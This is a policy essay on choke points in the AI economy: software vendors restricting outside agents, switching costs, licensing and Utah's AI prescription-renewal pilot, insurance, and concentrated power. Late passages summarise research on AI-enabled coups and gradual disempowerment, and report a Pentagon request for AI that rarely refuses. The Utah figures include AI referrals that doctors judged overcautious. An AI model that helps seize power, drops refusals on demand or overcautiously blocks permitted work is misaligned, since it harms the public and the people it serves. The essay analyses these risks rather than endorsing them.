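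The combined lawsuits against OpenAI in New York may test the reasoning next. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that developers who copy without paying harm an existing market for licences, citing deals such as Amazon's with the New York Times and Perplexity's with Getty Images. The argument is somewhat circular, because developers have less reason to buy licences if the law lets them copy for free. Both California judges rejected it. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that US courts had still not settled the matter in November 2026.

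For now, most owners of training data have an uncertain claim to payment. They could gain more power if a court ordered a developer to stop using a model, but the developer could then train another on works it had bought, licensed or found in the public domain. Owners have the most power over a small competitor that can't afford to wait for a court ruling.

### How a vendor can shut out agents

A company can't replace its own records by buying somebody else's. The company owns its records, but the vendor of its accounting or sales software controls which other programs can read or change them. The vendor can slow down its API, charge for each request or forbid certain uses in the contract.

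Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, used two of these methods in May 2025. It banned bulk export through its API and limited commercial apps outside its own marketplace to one request a minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app would need 15 months to copy ten million messages. Glean, which sells a tool for searching all of a company's software, told customers that the new terms would stop it from keeping an index of their Slack messages. Slack later offered an interface that lets approved assistants search messages without storing them.

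SAP went further in April 2026. Many large companies use the German firm's software to run their accounts, purchasing and stock. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a new policy that bars outside AI agents from planning and carrying out actions through SAP's APIs, except by routes SAP has endorsed. The policy applies the same rule to large-scale copying of records to other systems and prohibits workarounds.

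Microsoft's finance agent can read a company's SAP accounts only through Joule, SAP's own assistant. SAP's chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, told Techzine that this was the only way for agents to get access. SAP can measure the traffic and charge for it. It made the connection free until the end of 2026, but had not disclosed its 2027 prices when Forrester wrote about three weeks before enforcement was due to begin in June.

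Customers objected that they couldn't tell what the policy allowed. For example, it gave no figure for "large-scale" copying. DSAG, the German-speaking SAP user group, warns in *New SAP API Policy* that the policy could disrupt essential business processes or make their legal status uncertain. The group demanded clear limits in the contract, time to adapt and protection for existing connections, according to CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI*.

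Forrester warned that a security patch in June would cut off a common method of copying records in bulk, but DSAG understood that existing connections would face no technical restrictions in the short term.

SAP defends the policy on the grounds that it built its APIs for requests such as fetching a sales order, and that agents use them very differently. Chief executive Christian Klein said SAP had to slow down an API that received millions of calls, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. Customers may keep using interfaces they have built themselves. Concern about overload is reasonable, but a limit on the number of requests would address it without sending competitors' agents through Joule.

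SAP kept its approach. In October 2026 its technology chief, Philipp Herzig, called the strategy open and said outside agents could work with SAP's through an "agent gateway" (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*). Customers can choose which agents to use, but SAP still runs the gateway.

At a recent conference, Salesforce showed a possible way around it when its agent entered suppliers into SAP through the ordinary screens that employees use. Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about whether this broke SAP's policy. Like Perplexity's shopping assistant on Amazon, the agent can do what a person could, but the system's owner may still object. Using screens is also likely to be slower than using an API, and a redesigned form could cause the agent to make errors.

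Forrester thinks SAP is restricting competitors because SAP's own AI products are behind. It also thinks customers will trust SAP less as a result, and they may negotiate harder or delay new contracts. But a customer that decides to leave SAP still has to get its records out and make them work in another system.

### What it costs to leave

Cheap software should make it easier for companies to leave their vendors. Hydari and Muzaffar explain that companies used to buy complete packages because connecting separate products cost more than the package's higher price. Agents can now do much of that connecting. They can also rename fields, match duplicate customers, translate old notes and write the programs that load everything into a new database. But switching involves more than this work, so a vendor like SAP can still keep customers it treats badly.

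The table splits the cost of leaving an accounting system into four parts. The figures are invented for a medium-sized company, and the last column is a guess at what agents might save.

| Part of the cost | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Converting records and connections | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Retraining staff | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected cost of errors | $200,000 | $160,000 |
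| Permission to extract the records | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $850,000 | $440,000 |

The cost of conversion falls most because the work is largely programming, and a company can check much of the result. For example, it can run the old and new systems together for a month and compare every balance. AI agents can also answer employees' questions about the new system, but employees still need time to change their habits.

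The expected cost of errors is the chance of a serious failure multiplied by the damage. The table assumes a 5 percent chance of losing $4 million before agents and a 4 percent chance with them. Agents can catch many mistakes, but they may miss a customer's special discount that a clerk recorded in a comments box in 2014. Hydari and Muzaffar warn of "rule debt", the later cost of governing business rules that a company has moved out of its software and into an agent's instructions. If the move is hurried, nobody may be sure which rules the agent is following.

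Agents can write a program in minutes to copy the records, but this doesn't reduce what the vendor charges for permission, because the vendor can refuse to let the program run.

A vendor can overcharge a customer by roughly the cost of leaving, spread over the years the customer expects to stay. Over five years, that is $170,000 a year before agents and $88,000 with them, so lock-in has weakened by almost half. The vendor could restore the old cost of leaving by raising its charge for extraction from $50,000 to $460,000. As conversion gets cheaper, vendors therefore have more reason to control extraction. That may be one reason Slack and SAP tightened their rules when they did, though both also want to sell AI products.

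A small company can often re-enter its data by hand if its old vendor makes exporting difficult. The Hong Kong firm that replaced its personnel system had 70 employees, so someone could have retyped their details in a few days. A manufacturer with 20 years of orders in SAP's software needs to extract them in bulk, and until it has moved, the software passes all four tests of a choke point. SAP doesn't have this power over new companies, which can choose another vendor.

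### When the law opens the records

Portability rules give people or companies a right to take their data elsewhere, which can remove the part of the cost of leaving that agents can't. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to let customers leave with no more than two months' notice and take their data with them. From January 2027, providers can't charge for the switch. In the example above, these rules would cut the cost of leaving to $390,000 and prevent the vendor from raising it through extraction fees. A company that runs the software on its own servers gets less help, because the switching rules cover cloud services.

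The right to leave also does little to help a company that wants to keep SAP and use another firm's agent. The agent needs daily access and may have to change records as well as read them. When a customer uses two services side by side, the Data Act limits what a provider can charge for transferring data out to the provider's own costs. It is unclear whether this limit would cover SAP's charges for outside agents.

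Competition law can help in some cases. To avoid a European fine, SAP agreed in July 2026 to make it easier to change support providers and to drop the fees it charged customers who came back (Hale, 2026, *SAP sides with customers by making it easier to switch*). But those commitments concern maintenance and support, so they don't open SAP's APIs to outside agents.

US health law comes closer to what an agent needs. It forbids developers of certified medical records software from unreasonably blocking access to patients' information, and requires them to provide a standard API. Patients can use the API to send their list of medicines to an app of their choice. The two people with the prescription app therefore have a legal way to get the list even if the clinic's vendor sells a competing app. But the API mainly lets apps read records, so the vendor has more control over whether the app can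 add a new prescription to the clinic's system.

In the United States, uncertainty about a data portability rule gave JPMorgan Chase room to charge for customers' bank records, although the technology for sharing them had not changed. In July 2025 the bank told the companies that connect bank accounts to financial apps that it would start charging for the data. Financial technology firms objected, but in September one of the largest, Plaid, agreed to pay. A federal rule issued in 2024 would have banned such charges, but the consumer finance regulator had decided to rewrite it, and in October 2025 a court blocked the regulator from enforcing it in the meantime.

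### Traces of use

A product's owner can usually keep its usage data exclusive simply by not sharing it. A search engine's owner can use such data to improve its rankings, and an AI assistant's owner can use it to decide which services to absorb.

Privacy law does little to help competitors get data. Under EU law, people can ask for a copy of the personal data they have given one company and take it to another. But a rival that wants data from millions of users would have to persuade each of them to do this. The US court order requiring Google to share some of its search data is much more useful to a rival because it covers many users at once.

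When software is cheap to build, there are more products, but not more of the data that products collect through use. If the number of new apps doubles while their total use stays flat, as it roughly has in Apple's App Store, the average new app collects half as much data. Established products keep their data advantage even if a competitor can copy every feature.

The value of that advantage depends on the product. The prescription app's developers could probably find their worst mistakes by watching a few hundred patients use it, and they could pay testers to be the first hundred. A search engine has to handle billions of rare questions, many of which no tester would think to ask.

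## Licences and legal responsibility

Suppose the prescription app has a patient's list of medicines and can detect that she needs another 90 days of a blood-pressure drug. An agent can write the renewal in a second, but she still can't get the drug without a legally valid prescription. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, only licensed prescribers can renew one, and pharmacists generally don't qualify.

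Governments reserve many activities for people or companies that have permission.

| Permission | Who grants it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Professional licence | A medical board, bar or similar body | A person may prescribe drugs, represent clients in court or sign an audit |
| Product approval | A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A company may sell a medical product for a stated use |
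| Charter or company licence | A banking or insurance regulator | A company may take deposits or sell insurance |

A developer who is refused a copyright licence can often use other works, but someone who is refused a medical licence has no other legal way to practise medicine. The permissions in the table also identify who is responsible for errors. For example, a doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose her licence, and the patient can sue her.

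### Moving the interface without the accountability

Because of this duty to answer for errors, Hydari and Muzaffar expect signatures, approved procedures, evidence and trusted records to keep specialist AI firms profitable, even when a general model can draft just as well. Specialist firms also have more reason to build these things than a general developer like OpenAI does. A system for storing audit evidence is useless to a clinic, so OpenAI gains more from improving something it can use in every field, such as planning.

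They distinguish the interface, where a user asks for work and sees the result, from accountability, which covers who keeps the evidence, controls the decision and answers for it. The interface can often move to another company's assistant, but accountability often has to stay where it is. For example, a patient could ask ChatGPT for a prescription renewal, and it could pass the request to the two developers, whose prescriber would decide and keep the record.

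The developers would be in a weaker position if ChatGPT also took the patient's history, showed her the warnings and stored her answers. OpenAI would then hold most of the evidence behind the decision, and the developers would supply little more than a prescriber's name. Hydari and Muzaffar think firms often give up control of such evidence by accident, because collecting it looks like ordinary office work.

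Three tasks show how far the argument applies. The easiest is building an internal tool to schedule a clinic's staff. A manager can spot mistakes, such as two nurses assigned to the same room, and the clinic was already responsible for its own rota. Nobody outside the clinic has to approve the tool, so the clinic can build it and start using it the same day.

Hydari and Muzaffar use an audit as their accounting example, and it suits their argument much better than a tax return would. A tax return is a legal document, and a mistake can lead to a penalty, but an American can prepare one with any software and sign it herself under penalty of perjury. She takes on the required legal responsibility without charge, so accountants can't stop her from using cheap software, although she may still pay one for advice. Investors rely on an audit, so a company can't sign off its own accounts.

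Software can take a patient's history and check for dangerous drug combinations, but the law requires a licensed prescriber to make the final decision and sign the prescription. Hydari and Muzaffar call such work "dual-track": a firm can let other companies' agents use the parts that are easy to check, while keeping control of the final commitment.

They accept that accountability can move once results are standard enough to check by sampling, and once regulators and customers agree to the change. For example, lawyers now use software to sort documents in large lawsuits. Robo-advisers manage investments automatically, but the companies behind them still owe clients the legal duties of an investment adviser.

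### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026 Utah began letting a company called Doctronic test a product much like the prescription app. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions from Doctronic's AI. The AI checks her prescription against a national pharmacy database and can renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, 191 drugs are eligible. The AI can't prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

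Utah did this by waiving its own rules for one company. The terms appear in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026):

- The agreement lasts 12 months, and Doctronic can request one extension of up to another 12.
- The state's licensing division won't penalise Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals.
- The division won't discipline the prescriber named on a renewal just for relying on the AI, provided that the prescriber has no direct contact with the patient.
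- Patients keep every legal remedy they had before.
- Doctronic or the state's AI office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

The named prescriber is protected from much of the responsibility that used to come with a signature. An injured patient can sue Doctronic, but it is unclear whether the company would be liable in the way a doctor is. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said courts hadn't settled the question, mostly because nobody had asked them to (Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026)).

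The first results cover five months in which doctors reviewed every decision. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. They judged 69 percent of the referrals necessary and the rest overcautious. The AI and the first reviewing doctor therefore agreed on about 85 of every 100 requests.

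Fierce Healthcare also reports that 97 percent of renewals were found appropriate by at least one of two doctors. That measure is generous because a renewal counts as a success even when the doctors disagree. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review.

Agreement between the AI and doctors also doesn't show how often the AI makes rare, dangerous mistakes. For a second Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, the state's Department of Commerce set a first stage of 250 requests under a doctor's supervision. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 requests, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be 0.999^250, or about 78 percent. The state would need about 3,000 requests without such a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000.

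In its second phase, Doctronic plans to have doctors check only 10 percent of renewals. At the first-phase rates, doctors would still handle 352 of every 1,000 requests, made up of 280 referrals and checks on 72 of the 720 renewals.

That phase has taken longer to arrive than Doctronic expected. In July 2026 the company said it would soon fully automate renewals. But in November a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). The programme has nevertheless grown to include pilots by four companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

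The board that licenses Utah's doctors could not stop the trial, because another state office had authority to waive the licence requirement. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said members learned of the trial from the news. Eleven members asked the state to halt it, citing drug interactions and side effects. The state continued the trial and later set up a joint working group with the board.

The federal government might still intervene. The FDA regulates AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's product qualifies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic wouldn't say whether it had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbot, but it has indicated it will take a hands-off approach for now.

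### Legislatures can open or close the gate

State lawmakers introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law by the end of July. Some reserve work for people. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A bill introduced in Mississippi, *House Bill 1717* (Mississippi Legislature, 2026), would require a licensed clinician to approve AI output used in a diagnosis or treatment plan, and would also require a tamper-resistant log of who approved it. Such a law would make compulsory the evidence trails that Hydari and Muzaffar describe.

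Other restrictions are weaker. Oregon prohibits chatbots from using the title "nurse" (Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?*, 2025), but that rule alone doesn't stop them from giving a nurse's advice. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire while leaving the results for a professional to interpret, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

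The most far-reaching proposal to open medical licensing to AI is the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill that would let states license companies to provide care through AI. The institute argues that without such a licence, AI services can't get insurance payments and have to charge patients directly or sell to existing providers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the bill's September version, under which a company would first get a two-year provisional licence. If the state didn't decide within 90 days, the licence would be issued automatically on the company's sworn statement. No other licensing board, including a medical board like Utah's, could restrict the use of these services.

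Supporters say doctors are protecting their incomes. Adam Meier, Cicero's director of health policy, attributes much of the resistance to economic interests and fears about jobs. Access to care is also a problem. Doctronic wrote in its proposal to the state that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A rule that makes patients wait for a signature can harm them if they run out of medicine.

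The doctors' safety concerns don't depend on their motives, though. Smith notes that Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and says he often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. The model bill also protects incomes, by capping some damages for companies in its trial programme and shielding the doctor each company names as medical director from automatic professional liability for what the AI does.

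The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, opposes giving AI a licence to practise medicine. It favours authorising an AI system to perform a defined clinical task once there is evidence that it does so well. That seems more defensible, since success at renewing a blood-pressure drug is little evidence of skill at diagnosing chest pain. But someone still has to decide how well a system must perform. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asks whether a sepsis algorithm should need 95 percent accuracy, or 80 or 70, and admits that nobody knows.

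Nonalgorithmic reports that lawmakers introduced earlier versions of Cicero's bill in two states, Idaho and Iowa, and it has so far failed in both. Professional licences are therefore harder to remove than they might seem from a single waiver. But a legislature can remove the legal protection that a licence holder's income depends on in one session, whereas a rival to TSMC would need years to build factories.

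### Who will insure the errors

A company with legal permission to operate may still need insurance to do so safely. The Insurance Services Office drafts standard policies that many US insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced an optional clause that removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Another law firm, Lathrop GPM, says some insurers exclude any loss that involves AI.

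Insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to use ISO's clauses, but Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that nobody yet knew how many would adopt them. The clauses apply to general liability policies, while a prescribing error would normally fall under malpractice insurance. Doctronic says it has the first malpractice policy of its kind for AI, so at least one insurer was willing to take the risk.

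That risk is hard to price when errors are rare. Suppose a harmful renewal leads to a $500,000 claim. If the AI makes one such error in 100,000 renewals, expected claims come to $5 per renewal. At one in 10,000, they come to $50, more than the $39 Doctronic charges for a video visit with a doctor. Reviewing a few hundred cases isn't enough to tell which rate is right, so a cautious insurer might charge for the higher one or refuse coverage.

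Cicero's bill would give insurers more power because it requires AI providers to carry malpractice cover, and a company that no insurer accepted couldn't get a licence. Insurers compete, so a company refused by one can usually find another, but a standard exclusion clause makes it easier for many of them to refuse at once. These exclusions may be temporary. Fenwick compares them with those for cyberattacks, which insurers first excluded from ordinary policies and later covered in separate ones.

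### Hiring or buying the licence holder

A software company that lacks a licence can pay someone who has one. Doctronic told Utah that it had doctors in all 50 states, including more than 100 in Utah. The two developers could also hire a prescriber. They would need a prescriber's signature, but thousands of people can provide one, so if the first asked for too much money, they could approach another.

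In May 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Clients approve each step, and the AI can't propose case law. The regulator could license the firm and hold named solicitors accountable, so it didn't need to license the AI as a lawyer.

Investors can also buy firms that already have licensed staff and clients. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Crete, which is backed by the investment firm Thrive Capital, planned to spend $500 million buying US accounting firms and was building AI tools for them with OpenAI. The buyer gets clients who trust their accountant and years of those clients' records, which are harder to replace than the licence.

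Ownership rules limit this strategy. Most US states don't let non-lawyers own law firms, though Arizona has allowed it since 2021 and licensed the accounting firm KPMG to practise law in 2025. Most states also require accountants to control a firm that signs audits, so investors usually buy the rest of the business and leave the audits in a separate firm. A company can often offer bank accounts without its own charter by working through a partner bank, and the United States has more than 4,000 banks.

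### Who gains from a required signature

Cheap software could make each signature less valuable even while the law still requires it. Suppose a doctor costs $180 an hour and can renew six prescriptions in that time, so each renewal costs $30. If AI takes the history and checks for problems, she might approve 60 an hour, at $3 each. Unless patients want ten times as many renewals, companies will need fewer hours of doctors' time for this work. A state could restore some scarcity by limiting how many renewals a doctor may approve per hour. With a limit of 12, each would cost $15.

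Licensing boards gain little money when software becomes cheap to build, because they don't collect a share of what doctors earn. They can gain influence if more companies need their approval, but legislatures decide how much of that influence they keep. The power to refuse approval ultimately belongs to lawmakers and the agencies they authorise.

Large firms have an advantage because they can spread the cost of getting permission over more customers. Anderson expects companies to face a patchwork of state rules for the next year or two, and thinks some may decide that small states aren't worth the trouble. If legal advice, testing and reporting cost $100,000 per state, covering all 50 would cost $5 million, a thousand times the $5,000 it took to write the prescription app. That would be $500 for each of the app's 10,000 customers, but $5 each for a company with a million.

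Licensing AI companies directly could increase this advantage. The Iowa bill would have licensed "a corporate or legal entity". Such a company could serve as many patients as its computers could handle, whereas a licensed doctor is limited by working hours. A state that now depends on thousands of prescribers might then depend on two or three companies for routine renewals. If doctors stopped handling renewals, patients whom those companies refused would have few alternatives.

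## From scarce inputs to concentrated power

Control of a choke point can bring the power to charge, to exclude, to observe and to influence politics. If a state depends on two companies for routine prescription renewals, for example, either company can raise its fee, turn a patient away, see which drugs its patients take, and lobby the legislators who decide whether a third company gets a licence. Only the power to exclude, or to set the terms of access, comes with every choke point. The other powers may belong to somebody else, and some people have them without controlling a choke point.

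### Four powers in different hands

Owners of existing power plants can charge PJM a scarcity price, but they can hardly withhold electricity from a particular data centre. China cut American buyers off from its gallium and earned nothing from doing so. ASML can charge a great deal for its EUV machines, but it needs the Dutch government's permission to sell them to China and has never shipped one there.

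A single contract can also separate these powers. In April 2026 Google announced it would supply AI to the US military for classified work. According to *“我为自己的工作感到羞耻”* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, the deal permits any lawful government purpose but says the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned in October from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto particular uses and little knowledge of them. If he is right, Google can charge the Pentagon but can see little of what it does with the models and cannot cut it off for misusing them.

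A group can also have political influence without controlling a choke point. Doctors are too numerous to control one, but their associations can lobby against medical licences for AI. Money makes lobbying easier. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to acquire political power, which it can use to protect its market.

American railroads did this in the nineteenth century. A guest interviewed by the journalist Derek Thompson credits them with creating modern political lobbying. They did favours for "friends" in politics, banking and business, who mostly returned the favours. Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, fears that the largest AI and cloud companies could bring such corruption back. The events of June 2026 fit this warning badly. The Trump administration made Anthropic take its newest models offline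 within days of their release, which a company that had captured the government would presumably have prevented.

### How states use other people's networks

Banks built the SWIFT messaging network to avoid depending on one company, but it became a much larger choke point than the one they had feared. Farrell and Newman recount that in the early 1970s banks still arranged foreign transfers by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed its own messaging system and hoped to profit from spreading it. Its competitors worried about relying on that system, so a group of European and American banks set up SWIFT as a cooperative. About 500 firms used SWIFT in 1977, and by 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

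SWIFT lost much of its own power to exclude institutions. It had turned away La Poste, the French postal service, which also ran banking operations. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and made it open its membership. More institutions joined, so the network became harder to leave and more useful to governments. Open access protected banks from the network's owners, but not from the governments with authority over it. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began collecting SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 the European Union made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

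If regulators make the leading AI assistants carry every developer's service on fair terms, developers gain some protection, but the assistants become more central. A government that can force their owners to hand over conversations could then learn more than before. The law can also limit what governments learn. Farrell and Newman point out that European privacy rules restrict what internet companies collect and store, which leaves European governments less to ask for. People can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, so no assistant's owner has a record of what they asked.

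A government's power also depends on which part of a company it can reach. Liu and Turobov count separately the elements of the AI supply chain that a country's own firms provide and those that any firm produces on its territory. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland supply nine elements, but production and operations in Switzerland supply only one. Vietnam's own firms supply one element, while four are produced on its territory, including chip assembly and testing.

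One government can give orders to a company's managers while another stops the company's shipments. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of its chips, and carmakers began to run short of them. In November the Dutch government suspended its order.

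### When one owner holds several inputs

Concentration figures describe one market at a time, so they don't show whether the same people own a large share of everything. Song models how much this matters in an economy with cheap automated goods and a scarce asset, such as well-placed land. A person's access share is the fraction of the scarce good they end up using. It depends on their share of the asset and their share of purchasing power, which is what people have left after buying automated goods, not counting the asset.

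Suppose person *i* has purchasing power *b*_i and owns *E*_i units of the asset, whose price is *p*. Everyone in the model spends the same fraction δ of these combined resources on the scarce good, so person *i* uses δ(*b*_i/*p* + *E*_i) units. Everyone's use has to add up to the fixed supply *S*. If *Z* is total purchasing power, then

*S* = δ(*Z*/*p* + *S*), so 1/*p* = (1 − δ)*S*/(δ*Z*).

Putting that price back into person *i*'s use and dividing by *S* gives

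access share = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of the scarce asset.

The table shows two owners, A and B, when δ is 0.5. B has whatever A does not.

| Ownership | A's purchasing power | A's share of the asset | A's access share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is ahead in both | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A and B are each ahead in one | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| A and B own equal parts of the asset | 70% | 50% | 60% |

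The outcome is 70/30 when one owner is ahead in both purchasing power and the asset, and 50/50 when each owner is ahead in one. But a concentration index calculated separately for purchasing power and for the asset would be 5,800 in both cases, so it would not distinguish them.

Dividing the asset equally can therefore reduce inequality or increase it. A's share falls from 70 percent to 60 if A was ahead in both, but rises from 50 percent to 60 if B had owned most of the asset.

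In this model, owning computing power affects access only while it earns a rent. When chips limit production in Song's simulation, a person who gains another 10 percent of all computing rent gets an access share about 3 percentage points higher. The gain is close to zero when productivity has made an extra chip almost worthless.

In Song's model, owners can trade but can't refuse to deal, so the formula probably understates how much joint ownership helps the holders of choke points. The formula averages a 70 percent holding and a 30 percent holding to 50 percent, but a company that lacks one essential input may be unable to sell anything. Google has paid Apple billions of dollars to be the default search engine on the iPhone, but it pays nobody for that position in its own Chrome browser.

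*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as an actor's use of its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. This definition covers companies as well as states, and several companies now hold positions in many parts of the AI supply chain.

| Company | Chips | Computing power | Models | Routes to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
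| Google | Designs accelerators | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Android, Chrome |
| Microsoft | Designs accelerators | Azure | Own models, stake in OpenAI | Windows, GitHub |
| Amazon | Designs accelerators | Amazon Web Services | Own models, stake in Anthropic | Online shop |
| SpaceX | Terafab project, with Tesla | Own data centres | Grok | Cursor, X |

Google has the most complete set, and even Google depends on TSMC to make its chips.

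AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to win in AI because developers need more and more of their computing power and because the three companies can afford early losses. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports that Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, says three companies control two-thirds of AI computing power.

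A former US antitrust official argues in the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem* that cloud companies are taking controlling stakes in AI developers and steering the industry towards their infrastructure. "Controlling" looks too strong for the largest cases. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in 2025. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it, so neither can easily dictate to it alone.

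Joint ownership can also be good for customers. Akimitsu cites the economist Joseph Spengler, who showed in 1950 that a chain of monopolists charges more than a single company that owns every stage. Suppose a service costs nothing to supply, and customers buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of its price. A single owner earns the most by charging $50, selling 50 units for a total of $2,500. If one company controls the model and another the app, the model's owner charges $50 a unit and the app's owner adds $25. They sell 25 units at $75 and make $1,875 between them.

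Because customers pay less after a merger, a regulator who looked only at prices would approve it, even though the merged company no longer needs anyone else's consent.

### Engineers and the power to refuse

No single engineer holds a choke point, because an employer can hire another. But a large group that refuses together can hold one as long as the employer can't replace them.

The best-known case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, and about a dozen resigned. Google let its contract expire and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The staff had ended Google's involvement, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. Google dropped the weapons pledge in 2025.

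Google's staff had less success with the classified contract of 2026. About 600 employees reportedly opposed it (Kanchwala, 2026, *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience*). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the safety researcher Alex Turner describes trying for months to stop it. He appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and messaged the chief executive. Senior managers insisted during this time that the company would not give in, but it then signed the contract.

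Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, stopped work the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Even if Google's staff had stopped the contract, the Pentagon would still have had seven suppliers, because OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection have signed similar agreements.

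In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who have spent years organising tech workers, date those workers' loss of leverage to 2022. They attribute it to higher interest rates, which made employers less generous, and to many executives turning against activist staff. Coding agents did not spread until 2025, so they can't have caused this loss, but they may keep engineers from regaining their leverage. US software publishers still employ almost as many people as in 2022, but engineers can lose leverage without losing their jobs, because leverage depends on how well the employer could manage without them.

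Jacobin also describes an Election Day strike by tech staff at the New York Times, which was well organised but failed to disrupt operations. Unlike a factory, a website keeps running after its workers walk out, until something breaks. AI agents could keep it running longer by making the repairs. Suppose a company has 100 engineers and needs 60 of them to keep a service going. If 41 refuse to work, the service stops. If agents let ten engineers do the same job, the service stops only if 91 refuse.

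*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to governments. People who want to seize power have needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, some of whom might refuse. If AI systems loyal to one leader could do the work, the leader would no longer need these people's consent.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a similar danger without a coup. It compares an automated state to rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil money and are less responsive to citizens because they don't need tax revenue from them. A government that needed few people to run it might become just as unresponsive.

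Some buyers may want AI that doesn't refuse. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports on a contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording in an early Pentagon draft, but even on that account, somebody at the Pentagon asked for it. The Pentagon says no current contract contains the wording. According to 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI* (2026), a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

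Davidson's answer, on a Future of Life Institute podcast, is to have AI systems do the refusing. Companies and governments could use systems that follow the law and company rules, and that report suspicious activity to several people with power. He wants these systems in place before AI development becomes very fast. They might be a stronger check than human staff, since every copy would follow the same rules and none would have a career to protect. But the people who write the rules can also change them, so the check would work only if outsiders could see which rules the systems were following.

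According to a comment on the LessWrong summary *AI-enabled coups*, would-be dictators have a reason to hesitate, because a leader who seizes power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use humans to control it.

Engineers may also regain some leverage by organising. Redwine says organising reached perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, and that a new wave has begun, mostly over AI. Mitbestimmungsportal's *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech* describes tech workers speaking out and joining unions. To have leverage, a union still needs its members to be able to withhold work that their employer can't give to an AI agent.

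### What pulls the other way

Cheap tools help small firms more as users of software than as sellers. The Hong Kong electronics firm, for example, saves money by building its own programs. A small firm that sells apps, however, has gained many new competitors but hardly any new demand.

Rivalry between large companies may protect people better. Doctorow (2026) argues in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* that large American AI companies fear competition more than their own technology, and would love to stop competing with one another and get protection from China. Competition helped Cursor when OpenAI cut it off. But it can't protect customers from a restriction that applies to every competing company, like the US government's limits on new models in June 2026.

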